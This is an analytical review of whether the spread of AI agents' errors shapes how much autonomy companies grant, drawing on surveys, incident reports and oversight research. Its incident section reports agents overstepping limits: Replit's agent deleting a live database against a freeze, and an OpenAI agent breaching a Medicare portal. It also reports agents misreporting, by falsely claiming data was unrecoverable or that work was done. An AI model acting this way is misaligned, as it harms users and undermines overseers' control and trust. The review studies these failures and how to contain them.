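Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, argue that how much of an occupation AI can take over depends on tolerance for risk as well as AI's ability. Four language models scored 2,087 O*NET work activities on technical feasibility (0 to 3) and on risk, meaning the harm a failure could do (1 to 5). A formula combined the two scores into an automation index. An activity with the top technical score gets an index of 1 if its risk is 1 or 2, 0.7 if its risk is 3, 0.3 if its risk is 4 (severe litigation), and 0 if its risk is 5 (injury or death). Each task takes the index of its least automatable activity, so one activity with a risk of 5 sets the whole task to zero.

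Just over half of the 923 occupations score below 0.3 on the index, which Gao and Huang attribute largely to commercial and physical risk. But risk limits automation in their results because their formula includes that limit, and it would do so even if companies ignored risk. They call the thresholds heuristic and invite others to adjust them using insurance data. The index can't be evidence that risk holds companies back until someone compares it with what they actually delegate.

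The ranking of occupations hardly changed when Gao and Huang made the limits looser or stricter, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. They present this as evidence that risk is important, but it could equally mean that the limits matter little because the technical scores determine most of the ranking. They didn't report a version with no risk limits, which would help to settle this.

Twenty experts in risk and management also rated the activities whose risk the models disagreed about most, and their ratings were 0.35 points higher on average than the models' ratings. Managers who see more risk may well grant less autonomy. But the experts rated how bad a failure would be, so an activity can score 5 even if its mistakes never affect any other work.

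Such indices can be far from actual use, as they are for receptionists. Gao and Huang place them among the 15 most automatable occupations, and *The Delegation Divide* gives them one of the largest shares of full delegation. Yet in a national survey reported in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), only 7.6 percent of American receptionists and information clerks reported using generative AI at work, the second-lowest rate of any occupation. The survey can also miss delegation, because if a company has an AI agent answer its phones, no receptionist will report using AI.

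### Slow adoption in safety-critical work

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, and that this will continue. Their main evidence is a list of about 50 systems used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most use simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor give safety as a major reason, because it is hard to test a complex model for every situation it will meet.

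Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the software company Epic that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool could "predict" sepsis that a doctor was already treating. They also point to medical device regulation and self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop because each round of testing on real roads had to be safe.

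The sepsis tool can also be used as an objection. Hospitals were using it on patients before anyone outside Epic had established how badly it worked, so serious consequences did not prevent its adoption. AI also spread quickly in military targeting despite the stakes. Old statistical methods may have survived for other reasons, since they are cheap, easy to explain in court and sometimes just as accurate.

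Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their claim is more about how severe errors are than how far they spread, since a missed case of sepsis doesn't make the next patient's diagnosis wrong. Their essay does mention one clear cascade, the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably helped to drive share prices down within minutes. Exchanges then adopted new curbs, such as circuit breakers that pause trading. Autonomy therefore came before much of the containment, the reverse of the predicted order.

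Newer figures on adoption give the claim mixed support. By May 2026, 45 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, according to Bick and colleagues. The table gives rates for some of the occupations with the highest and lowest use in their survey, based on four pooled rounds from August 2025 to May 2026.

| Occupation | Share using generative AI at work |
|---|---|
| Information security analysts | 85.4% |
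| Public relations specialists | 80.4% |
| Personal financial advisors | 79.7% |
| Software developers | 78.8% |
| Market research and marketing specialists | 78.7% |
| Stockers and order fillers | 14.8% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 11.3% |
| Licensed practical and vocational nurses | 10.4% |
| Animal caretakers | 5.3% |

Security analysts and financial advisers use AI about as much as people in public relations, even though a security analyst's mistake can expose a whole company and a financial adviser's can cost a client their savings. Nurses and cleaners both use it very little, so physical work explains the nurses' low rate at least as well as safety does. Bick and colleagues think that responsibility or liability may also limit use in care and safety work, though they don't separate these effects.

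Finance was also prominent among the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed. Respondents could name several fields, and 44 percent named finance and banking, compared with 48 percent who named technology. If strict regulation and costly mistakes kept agents out of a whole sector, finance should have been much further behind technology.

Differences between countries point to causes outside the work itself. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) found that generative AI use at work ranged from under 3 percent to 25 percent across 35 European countries. Exposure strongly predicted who used it, especially in countries with more digital technology and workplace training. A bookkeeping error spreads in much the same way in any country, so the way errors spread can hardly explain these gaps.

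None of these figures measures autonomy, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about use and right about unsupervised decisions.

### The missing regression

No published study appears to have tested whether the spread of errors predicts where companies let AI work alone. Such a test would compare many tasks and estimate an equation like this one:

autonomy = a + b₁ × spread + b₂ × capability + b₃ × verification cost + b₄ × regulation + b₅ × severity + other differences

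b₁ is the change in autonomy associated with a wider spread of errors, holding the other listed factors constant. The prediction implies that b₁ is negative. A full test would also control for reversibility and how much money automation would save.

The closest published work measures only parts of this. Stein compared the number of tools for agents with the stakes of each occupation, and Demirer and colleagues tested whether AI use clusters in neighbouring tasks, but neither measured how far a mistake would spread. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) only lists regulation and the consequences of error, as a single category, among the reasons people remain responsible for work AI could do.

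O*NET's "consequence of error" rating is an obvious candidate for the severity variable. It measures how serious the result would usually be if a worker made a mistake that "was not readily correctable". A crane operator who drops a load may kill someone, but the mistake doesn't make later lifts go wrong. A clerk who mistypes an exchange rate can make every invoice wrong that day, but someone can correct the rate and reissue the invoices. The crane operator should get the higher rating even though the clerk's mistake spreads further, partly because the rating excludes mistakes that are easy to correct. O*NET's *Work Context* file also lists the rating by occupation, so a nurse's injections and stationery orders would share one score.

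An older list of O*NET's job characteristics includes several items that come closer to the other variables.

| O*NET item | What it asks | Variable it could stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of decisions | How decisions affect other people or the employer's money and reputation | A mixture of severity and spread |
| Whole piece of work | Whether the worker completes a product or only a part that others finish | Dependence between steps |
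| Knowing one's own performance | Whether workers can tell, after finishing, if they did well | Verification cost |

A direct measure of how far errors spread would be better. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to invent 8,356 ways in which agents could cause harm in 2,078 O*NET tasks. Each scenario has a severity label and belongs to one of three layers, the last of which covers consequences beyond the individual task. A researcher could count a task's scenarios in that layer, but the model was instructed to consider every layer, so the count would partly reflect the prompt. It may be more reliable to ask workers how much other work would be wrong if they made a mistake in the task and nobody noticed for a week.

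For capability, the regression can use workers' evaluations of AI on thousands of real labour-market tasks from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). It tests the weaker version of the prediction if capability is measured as accuracy per step, and the stronger version if it is measured as success on the whole task. Tolerance for mistakes also matters. A survey in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) measured it by asking how often employees typically get a task wrong, but the survey dates from late 2023 and covered only tasks that involve vision.

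The effort of verification is harder to reduce to one number. Huang and colleagues point out that a quick look catches obvious errors, while deeper checks may require an expert or a second calculation. A fair comparison would set the level of thoroughness in advance, for example by measuring the time needed to catch 90% of errors.

The equation would also need to let the effect of spread vary with verification cost, because the chaining model implies that dependence between steps can encourage or discourage autonomy. If spread raises autonomy in half the tasks and lowers it equally in the other half, b₁ will be close to zero, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that spread doesn't matter.

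Researchers would also have to measure spread before companies rebuilt the work for agents, and then record when each task reached a given level of autonomy. They would need many tasks. If spread and verification cost had a correlation of 0.9, it would take about five times as many tasks to estimate b₁ as precisely as if the two were uncorrelated.

In an experiment for *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. Each manager read a randomly assigned description of the work as either standardised or complex, meaning that it needed professional judgment, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving. Managers who read about complex work were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee. They also rated human oversight as 0.15 points more important.

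This is good evidence that the kind of task affects managers' stated choices, but complex tasks differ from simple ones in several ways. Rost and Stephany expected mistakes in complex work to be harder to detect and more serious, and managers may also think AI is worse at it. The same design could isolate the spread of errors by describing identical work in four versions. In two versions, a mistake would affect only one customer's file, and in the other two it would carry over into every later file. Within each pair, a colleague could check the result in one minute in one version and in one hour in the other. If managers grant less autonomy when mistakes carry over, even with a one-minute check, then spread matters separately from how long checking takes. Researchers would still have to find out whether managers act this way when a real agent is available and a competitor is already using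 it.

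## Incident reports where errors spread beyond the task

Incident reports supplement surveys of what companies let agents do by describing what went wrong afterward. Some incidents begin with an honest mistake, while others involve misconduct, in which a model gets around a limit or gives a false account of its work. Safeguards designed for random mistakes may not stop a model that keeps trying other ways around a limit.

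### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the app's live database after he had told it not to change any code, according to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025).

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had reached the live data, which "should never be possible". Separate databases for development and live use would have confined the mistake to the development data. Lemkin's freeze on changes couldn't, because it was only an instruction. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of 30 public reports about coding agents, has a category for cases where people treat a soft instruction as a hard limit.

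The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. He tried anyway and succeeded, according to his post reproduced by LatestLY. If he had believed the agent, a reversible mistake could have become permanent. It is unclear whether the false answer was misconduct. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

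Nobody seriously disputes the deletion, but some accounts of it are unreliable. The OECD's entry, which is labelled "AI generated", refers to "permanent data loss". Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking". Language models produce such explanations afterwards, when asked, so the quote is poor evidence of why the agent ran the commands.

### The AWS outage of December 2025

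Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, were using the company's coding agent Kiro to change a live system. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour outage. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* takes this account from the Financial Times, which spoke to four people familiar with the incident. Rebuilding from scratch is a normal way to repair a test system, so this looks like an honest mistake about the consequences of doing so on a live one.

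Amazon says the outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. So the separation between services and regions seems to have worked. Two other safeguards were missing: Amazon's AI tools had the permissions of a human operator, and nobody had to review their changes, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. AWS restored the service, and Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about it.

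Amazon blames "user error". It says someone had set the access controls wrongly and the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. This is compatible with the Financial Times's account, since the permissions determined how much damage a bad decision could do. AI made a difference only if an engineer with the same access would have been less likely to delete the environment, and neither account settles that. The newspaper also reported a second AWS outage. Amazon called that report entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

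### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

At Amazon's online shop, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated page of the company's internal wiki. Amazon says its systems allowed the engineer's error to have a "broader impact than it should have". This was probably the disruption of 2 March, which Amazon's AI assistant Q helped to trigger, according to internal documents described by NDTV. Shoppers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders, not all of which it could win back by correcting the times. An up-to-date wiki could have prevented the mistake, and releasing the change to fewer shoppers first could have limited the harm.

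Three days later, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in an outage, more than 50 times as many. Someone had deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process, and NDTV's summary of the documents doesn't mention AI as a cause. If AI wasn't involved, skipping that process did far more damage than bad advice from an AI tool.

Accounts differ on how much AI contributed overall. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but that someone deleted the phrase before a meeting about the outages. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. Both accounts could be true, because Amazon was referring to a single week and the document covered several months.

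### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. On 19 June 2026, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament.

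The agent's breach was misconduct, because its task didn't entitle it to restricted data. A wrong figure in its research would have been a local error, but this task affected another organisation's server because the agent could reach outside systems and the portal had a security flaw. The agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Tighter limits on its access or a more secure portal could have prevented the breach.

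*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) describes a breach that OpenAI has confirmed. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted data. Services Australia could repair the flaw but couldn't undo the disclosure. The main dispute is over OpenAI's response, which Australia's prime minister criticised. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but emailed Services Australia only on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency didn't notice the email for another day and a half. If the agent had altered a published statistic instead of copying files, people could have relied on the wrong number for almost three months.

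### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American missiles struck a school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The task was to select military targets, and the first mistake seems to have been the military's failure to update its information about the site. Bloomberg reported that Maven then recommended the site as a target.

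*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation of the strike. According to Bloomberg, Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed. Press reports also allege that people ignored warnings. A recent image of the site, and an analyst with time to study it, might have prevented the strike, which cannot be undone.

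This is the most disputed of the five accounts. Bloomberg relied on officials involved in an internal review that the Pentagon had not released by late November. Retired general David Petraeus said he believes a human made the final decision. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The case doesn't show that AI caused the strike, because even if Maven recommended the site, old information can also mislead analysts who don't use AI.

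### Connections that nobody checked

In all five cases, the work was connected to something that other people or systems relied on. At Replit, AWS and Services Australia, the agent could act on a live system. In the retail outage and the Minab strike, the mistake came from outdated information in a shared source. Narrower permissions would have helped in the first three cases but not in the other two. A second reviewer might also have missed the mistake in those two if they had consulted the same wiki or intelligence.

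A connection like this can also make it hard to judge an action in advance. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends stricter monitoring when stakes are high, actions are irreversible, or an agent has many tools and a lasting memory. It lists working in a test environment as reversible and deleting data as irreversible. Replit's agent seemed to be working in a test environment but was actually deleting data. The deletion turned out to be reversible because the old data still existed.

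In several cases, the people who set the task don't seem to have known how far it reached. This is more informative than finding a connection in every case, since a mistake can't spread without one. A company has to expect errors to spread before it can withhold autonomy for that reason. If companies often misjudge this, the actual spread of errors will predict autonomy poorly, even if they are as cautious as the prediction assumes. A statistical test would therefore have to measure both how far people expect errors to spread and how far they actually do.

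### Reports without a denominator

Incident reports don't show how often agents do the same work without harm. Suppose agents caption a million pictures and get 1 percent wrong, and carry out 100,000 database migrations and spoil 0.5 percent. That makes 10,000 wrong captions and 500 spoiled migrations. If one wrong caption in 10,000 makes the news, and one spoiled migration in 50, there will be one story about a caption and ten about migrations. Migrations will seem far more error-prone to the public, although agents fail at them at half the rate.

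Failures with no obvious symptoms often go unreported, even when they are expensive. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose an oversized database and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. A slightly wrong formula in a financial model doesn't produce a bill, so it might never be discovered.

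Companies may also know about an incident and not disclose it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not confirm that a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki site until Reuters reported it.

### Incident databases

Collecting incidents systematically corrects some of these biases. Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 issues that users had reported to 13 AI coding projects. AI models narrowed these down to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures. Because these came from bug reports rather than the news, they include many failures that no journalist would cover. Still, the reviewers rated 60 percent of the confirmed failures high or critical in severity, perhaps because people seldom report minor ones. In 134 cases, the agent permanently deleted data, code or system files without authorisation. In 86, it claimed without evidence to have done something.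 Al Hasan and Biswas call this "deception" but say the word describes the output rather than the model's intent.

Over 65 percent of the failures happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration, jobs in which agents change files and settings. Writing documentation accounted for about 8 percent. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that freedom to change a system raises the risk of serious failure. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that they counted failures without measuring failure rates. If bug fixing and setup also make up the same share of the work people give to coding agents, those jobs are no riskier than the rest.

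Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) cover a wider range of AI systems in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidate records, so an event that many outlets covered counts once. Of the remaining 487 records, 92 describe failures without an attacker, and 87 of those failures caused real harm. For generative AI systems that took an action themselves, the share of records with real harm rises steeply with autonomy.

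| Autonomy in the incident | Records | Share with real harm | Share from research demonstrations or vulnerability reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 92% |
| Needs approval for important actions | 25 | 8% | 92% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 69% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 44% |

This is weak evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because demonstrations and vulnerability reports rarely have victims and, as the last column shows, they make up most of the records on less autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues used the whole registry and gave every level of autonomy the same mix of sources, the shares became 42, 41, 34 and 45 percent, with no clear trend. Even these figures are uncertain, because the registry has very few real-world incidents involving systems that need approval.

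The registry has little information about containment. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show how any safeguard performed, and they contain too little about reversibility to analyse it. Kumar and colleagues also note that people seldom report safeguards that worked, so if a company's tests stop a thousand bad changes and miss one, the registry will include only the one they missed.

Unlike incident reports, records of ordinary use include the sessions where nothing went wrong, so they can be used to calculate failure rates. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 real coding sessions. A sample of that size can measure common failures well, but it is too small to measure rare disasters. If agents deleted a live database once in 100,000 sessions, there would be about a four-in-five chance that the sample contained no deletions.

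### Whether incidents led to less autonomy

If companies care about how far errors spread, we would expect them to restrict agents after an error spreads further than they anticipated. Four of the organisations involved made changes relevant to this prediction.

| Organisation | Changes after the incident | Effect on AI's autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Separate development and live databases, better recovery, a planning-only mode | Lower only if the user chooses planning-only mode |
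| AWS | Mandatory peer review for access to live systems, staff training | Lower on live systems |
| Amazon's retail business | 90 days of extra review for about 335 critical systems | Temporarily lower on those systems |
| US Central Command | Tighter targeting procedures, more AI to verify intelligence | Unclear |

Replit mainly made mistakes less damaging, so that the agent could keep its autonomy. This fits the objection that errors may stay local because a company wants to use agents, rather than the company wanting to use agents because errors stay local. Central Command, which runs US military operations in the Middle East, expanded its use of AI, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). If the additional AI uses the same outdated sources, it may confirm their mistakes.

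Amazon's retail business provides the best support for the prediction. Its managers added what they called "controlled friction" to the systems where a single bad change can affect every shopper. NDTV reports that engineers had to document each change to these systems in advance and have two people review it. The severity of errors and the systems' economic value could explain the choice of systems equally well, because these systems bring in the company's orders.

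Accounts differ on whether these rules were about AI. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) carried a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers needed no such approval. It may have required extra review for every change to the critical systems, with or without AI. The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) reported that Amazon had also set a target for 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Amazon seems to have restricted unreviewed changes in a few places while encouraging AI use almost everywhere else.

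All these organisations acted under public scrutiny. A company whose failure stayed private may have changed nothing, or may have stopped using agents without telling anyone. Records of how often AWS engineers let Kiro change live systems without review, before and after December 2025, would be better evidence than public statements from Amazon or its critics.

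## What follows for human oversight

Amazon's retail business reserved its extra reviews for systems where one bad change could reach every shopper. A company concerned about errors spreading could similarly put human checks where an AI agent's mistake would spread beyond the task or become irreversible, rather than at every step. It would treat an agent's good record in work that tolerates mistakes as weak evidence about work where errors cascade. It would also sometimes limit how far errors can spread instead of watching the agent more closely. This advice could be sound even if error compounding doesn't predict where autonomy spreads, because companies may grant autonomy for quite different reasons.

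### Checks at the point of no return

The earlier calculation for the customer-record migration showed that a few checkpoints bring most of the gain, but it treated all the steps as equally dangerous. Xu and colleagues work through a similar job in which some steps are more dangerous than others. An agent has to fix how a program handles dates and then run a migration on a live database. It takes ten actions: six reads, an edit to the code, a test run, the migration itself and a final query. The agent would probably make any mistake about dates in the edit, when anyone could still undo it. The mistake would do the damage at the ninth action, when the agent overwrites live records without a trial run. One check just before that action covers everything the agent has done so far.

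Their insurance scheme locates such points by giving each kind of action an irreversibility value between 0 and 1. These are some of the values:

| Action | Irreversibility |
|---|---|
| Reading, searching or a trial run | 0.00 |
| Writing to a file under version control | 0.10 |
| Adding to a database with rollback | 0.20 |
| Writing to a file without saved versions | 0.60 |
| Deleting with a way to restore | 0.70 |
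| Sending an email or other message | 0.80 |
| Completing a financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Deleting permanently | 1.00 |

The values are default assumptions, and companies should override them where backups or approval procedures change what they can undo. In the example, the migration gets 0.90. After adjusting for blast radius and the other factors, the migration's risk score is 0.62, compared with 0.08 for the edit and zero for the reads. The migration raises the estimated chance of failure from 6 to 23 percent, so with a threshold of 15 percent, the scheme would intervene before the agent ran it.

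### Harm from steps that are each reversible

An agent can also do irreversible harm without taking any step that looks dangerous. Reading scores zero in this scheme, however much the agent reads. An agent might read a confidential price list and later quote from it in a routine email. Neither step is wrong on its own, but together they disclose confidential prices, and a person who sees only the email may approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues more generally that the information someone needs to judge an action may lie outside the action.

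Small payments can add up to a large loss. If a company requires a person to approve payments above $1,000, 50 payments of $900 to a wrong account will go through without approval and cost the company $45,000. A step can also become irreversible with time. The company can cancel a scheduled payment until the bank's deadline, but after that the money is gone. The agent takes no new action when the deadline passes, so a check on its actions has nothing to stop.

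These cases change where the checks should go, but they don't justify checking every step. Someone who approved the 50 payments one at a time could easily miss the total. A limit on what the agent can pay each supplier per day would catch the problem, as would a review of the whole sequence before the bank's deadline. A harder objection to answer is that people often don't know where the boundaries are, so they can't put checks there. Replit's user, for example, thought he had frozen all changes to the code.

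### An agent that pays invoices

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical finance agent, which extracts data from invoices, compares them with purchase orders, sends them for approval and triggers payment. The table applies the irreversibility scale to this agent and adds three steps: the entry in the accounts, the change of bank details and the confirmation email. It assumes the company can restore earlier entries in its accounts.

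| Step | Irreversibility | Result of a mistake | Sensible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | 0.00 | A wrong amount carries over into later steps | A program adds up the line items |
| Compare it with the purchase order | 0.00 | The agent accepts a false or duplicate invoice | A program searches for the same invoice number |
| Enter it in the accounts | 0.20 | Reports are wrong until someone corrects the entry | Monthly reconciliation |
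| Change the supplier's bank details | 0.20 | Every later payment to that supplier goes astray | A person phones the supplier on a known number |
| Pay the invoice | 0.90 | The company may never recover the money | A person approves large sums, new accounts and mismatches |
| Email a confirmation | 0.80 | The supplier is briefly confused | None, if the wording is standard |

The scale underrates the change of bank details. In Xu and colleagues' formula, an action's score can't exceed its irreversibility, so this step can't score above 0.20, however many payments depend on it. A reviewer who later compares a payment with the supplier's record will find that they match, because both contain the wrong account number. The check has to come when the mistake passes from a single invoice into a record that other invoices share. The confirmation email scores high but needs little checking. A company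 deciding which steps to check therefore needs to consider both how irreversible an action is and how far a mistake in it would spread.

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 invoices a month. Checking each for five minutes would take a person 83 hours. If only 60 invoices involve large sums, new accounts or mismatches, the reviewer can spend 15 minutes on each and finish in 15 hours. If 1 percent of the other 940 invoices are wrong by $300 on average, the company loses about $2,800 a month. Checking those 940 for five minutes each would take another 78 hours. Even if the reviewer caught every mistake, this would be worthwhile only if their time cost less than $36 an hour.

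A held payment need not stop the agent's other work. Nannini and colleagues recommend suspending only the steps that depend on the held action and reassessing those steps once a person has decided. The agent can then go on to the next supplier's invoice, and the company has less reason to drop the check to save time.

### How well people check

All of this relies on reviewers noticing mistakes. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why they often can't. Designers automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine does it properly. Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Operators also lose skills they don't use, so they may be badly out of practice when they have to take over in an unusual situation. Bainbridge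 concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Her operators had too little to do, whereas people who approve an agent's actions often have too much. In an experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants answered permission prompts as an agent worked. They approved 96 (40 percent) of the 238 overreaching actions they saw. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with users' review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically.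 In 31, the prompt told the user too little, for example by showing a command that runs a script without showing what the script does.

Asking a person to approve more of an agent's actions can make the agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) imagines one reviewer who reads five requests carefully and another who has clicked "approve" 300 times by the time a malicious action appears. The paper treats human attention as a budget and argues that the safest number of requests is below the maximum. The experiment's figures roughly illustrate the trade-off. If people stop 60 percent of bad actions when they see every action, but would stop 90 percent if they saw only a few, then a filter that picks the few is better as long as it includes more than two thirds of the bad actions.

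Deciding everything in advance doesn't seem to solve the problem. Among the first 94 participants in the permission experiment, those who wrote their own policies beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who answered prompts. The policy group had only 16 people, so the true difference could be anywhere from 10 to 40 points, but the result is still a reason for companies to be cautious about replacing approvals with written rules. Experienced Claude Code users seem to take a different approach, approving more actions automatically but also interrupting more often.

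Reviewers would use their attention better if prompts showed an action's effects and whether it could be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* makes the second suggestion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists changes to the reviewer's job: rotating people between tasks, having them regularly work without AI, dropping volume targets, and not letting anyone approve output they benefit from. The last change matters for the delegation model described earlier, in which an employee saves effort by not checking while the employer bears most of the loss.

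Reducing checks brings back Bainbridge's problem. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong and a reviewer sees 20 a day, they will see a real mistake about once every 50 working days. The company could add test invoices with known mistakes to keep the reviewer in practice and measure how many mistakes they miss.

### Automated checkers with the same blind spots

A company could instead have a second AI system check the first. On long tasks, models that judge agents' work find the exact first mistake in at most about a third of failed runs, but a checker doesn't need to find the mistake if it can tell that something is wrong. It matters more whether the checker misses the same mistakes the agent makes.

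Suppose an agent gets 1 percent of steps wrong, and a checker catches 90 percent of mistakes, which the agent then corrects. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the agent's weaknesses, 0.1 percent of steps stay wrong. But if half of the agent's mistakes come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, the checker misses all of those and catches 90 percent of the rest, so 0.55 percent of steps stay wrong. The table shows how this difference affects the 100-step migration.

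| Checkers | Flawless migrations, independent mistakes | Flawless migrations, half the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% |
| One | 90% | 58% |
| Two | 99% | 60% |
| Three | 99.9% | 61% |

When checkers share the agent's blind spots, a second and third checker add almost nothing, although their agreement looks reassuring. A company could easily miss this in testing, because a checker will catch 90 percent of random mistakes planted in sound work whether or not it shares the agent's blind spots. The company has to test the checker on mistakes that the agent really made and that someone found by other means. The catch rate would then be only 45 percent, because the checker misses the half that falls in the shared blind spots and catches 90 percent of the rest.

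Using a different company's model to check the agent's work may help, but both models may have learned from similar text. A different source of information is a better safeguard. A program that compares an account number with one the supplier confirmed by phone will catch a misreading that two language models might share. But if the agent and the checker both rely on the same outdated record, as in Amazon's wiki case, they will agree on the wrong answer even if the two systems are unrelated.

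False alarms use up the reviewer's attention, which the checker was meant to save. If ten of 1,000 invoices are wrong, and the checker catches nine of them but also flags 5 percent of the correct ones, the reviewer gets about 58 warnings, and only nine are real. Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm operators, and that monitoring may cost about as much as running the agent.

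### Track records from forgiving work

An agent would need a long record of success elsewhere before a company could justify skipping some of these checks. Suppose an agent has captioned 1,000 pictures without a mistake. Its error rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, it would spoil a 100-step migration about one time in four. For the migration to succeed 99 percent of the time, the agent must make fewer than one mistake in 10,000 steps, and it would take about 30,000 flawless captions to show that it does.

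Records from forgiving work also tend to understate errors, because few people look for harmless mistakes. If users report only one wrong caption in 20, an error rate of 1 percent will look like 0.05 percent. The company would then expect 95 percent of migrations to succeed, when the true figure is 37 percent. A long list of approvals has a similar weakness, since *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust.

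The calculation also assumes that captions and migrations are equally difficult, which is doubtful. The models that Laban and colleagues tested, for example, handled Python code much better than most other documents. Xu and colleagues tested whether their insurance prices also work for a type of customer left out of the fitting. Compared with a flat price, their method cut the pricing error by 93 percent for coding customers but 69 percent for financial ones. This is weaker evidence, because the financial group had only 41 runs, all of which were coding runs with hypothetical losses attached.

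A good record elsewhere is still some evidence. Models that improve at one kind of work usually improve at others, and a company that ignored all experience from elsewhere could never let an agent attempt its first migration. But it can let the agent rehearse on copies of the database, which tests it on migrations without risking the real data. Even then, 20 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of 14 percent, and it would take about 300 to show that the rate is below 1 percent. Few companies will rehearse 300 migrations, so most need a way to limit the damage from a failure they can't rule out.

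### Containment instead of closer supervision

In Xu and colleagues' example, backups can reduce the risk as much as a reviewer can. If the company could roll back the live migration, the migration's irreversibility score would fall from 0.90 to 0.20. With everything else unchanged, its risk score would drop from 0.62 to 0.14, and the estimated chance of failure from 23 to about 7 percent, well below the threshold for stepping in. The agent would be just as likely to get the dates wrong, but under the scheme it could continue without a person.

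Limited permissions work similarly. An agent that summarises emails needs to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything, so Nannini and colleagues would give it a read-only connection. They don't count an instruction such as "do not delete files" as a security control, because the model may not follow it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, add that the form of an agent's actions affects the damage it can do. A single system command is easier to log than a long series of mouse clicks, but a mistake in it usually has wider effects.

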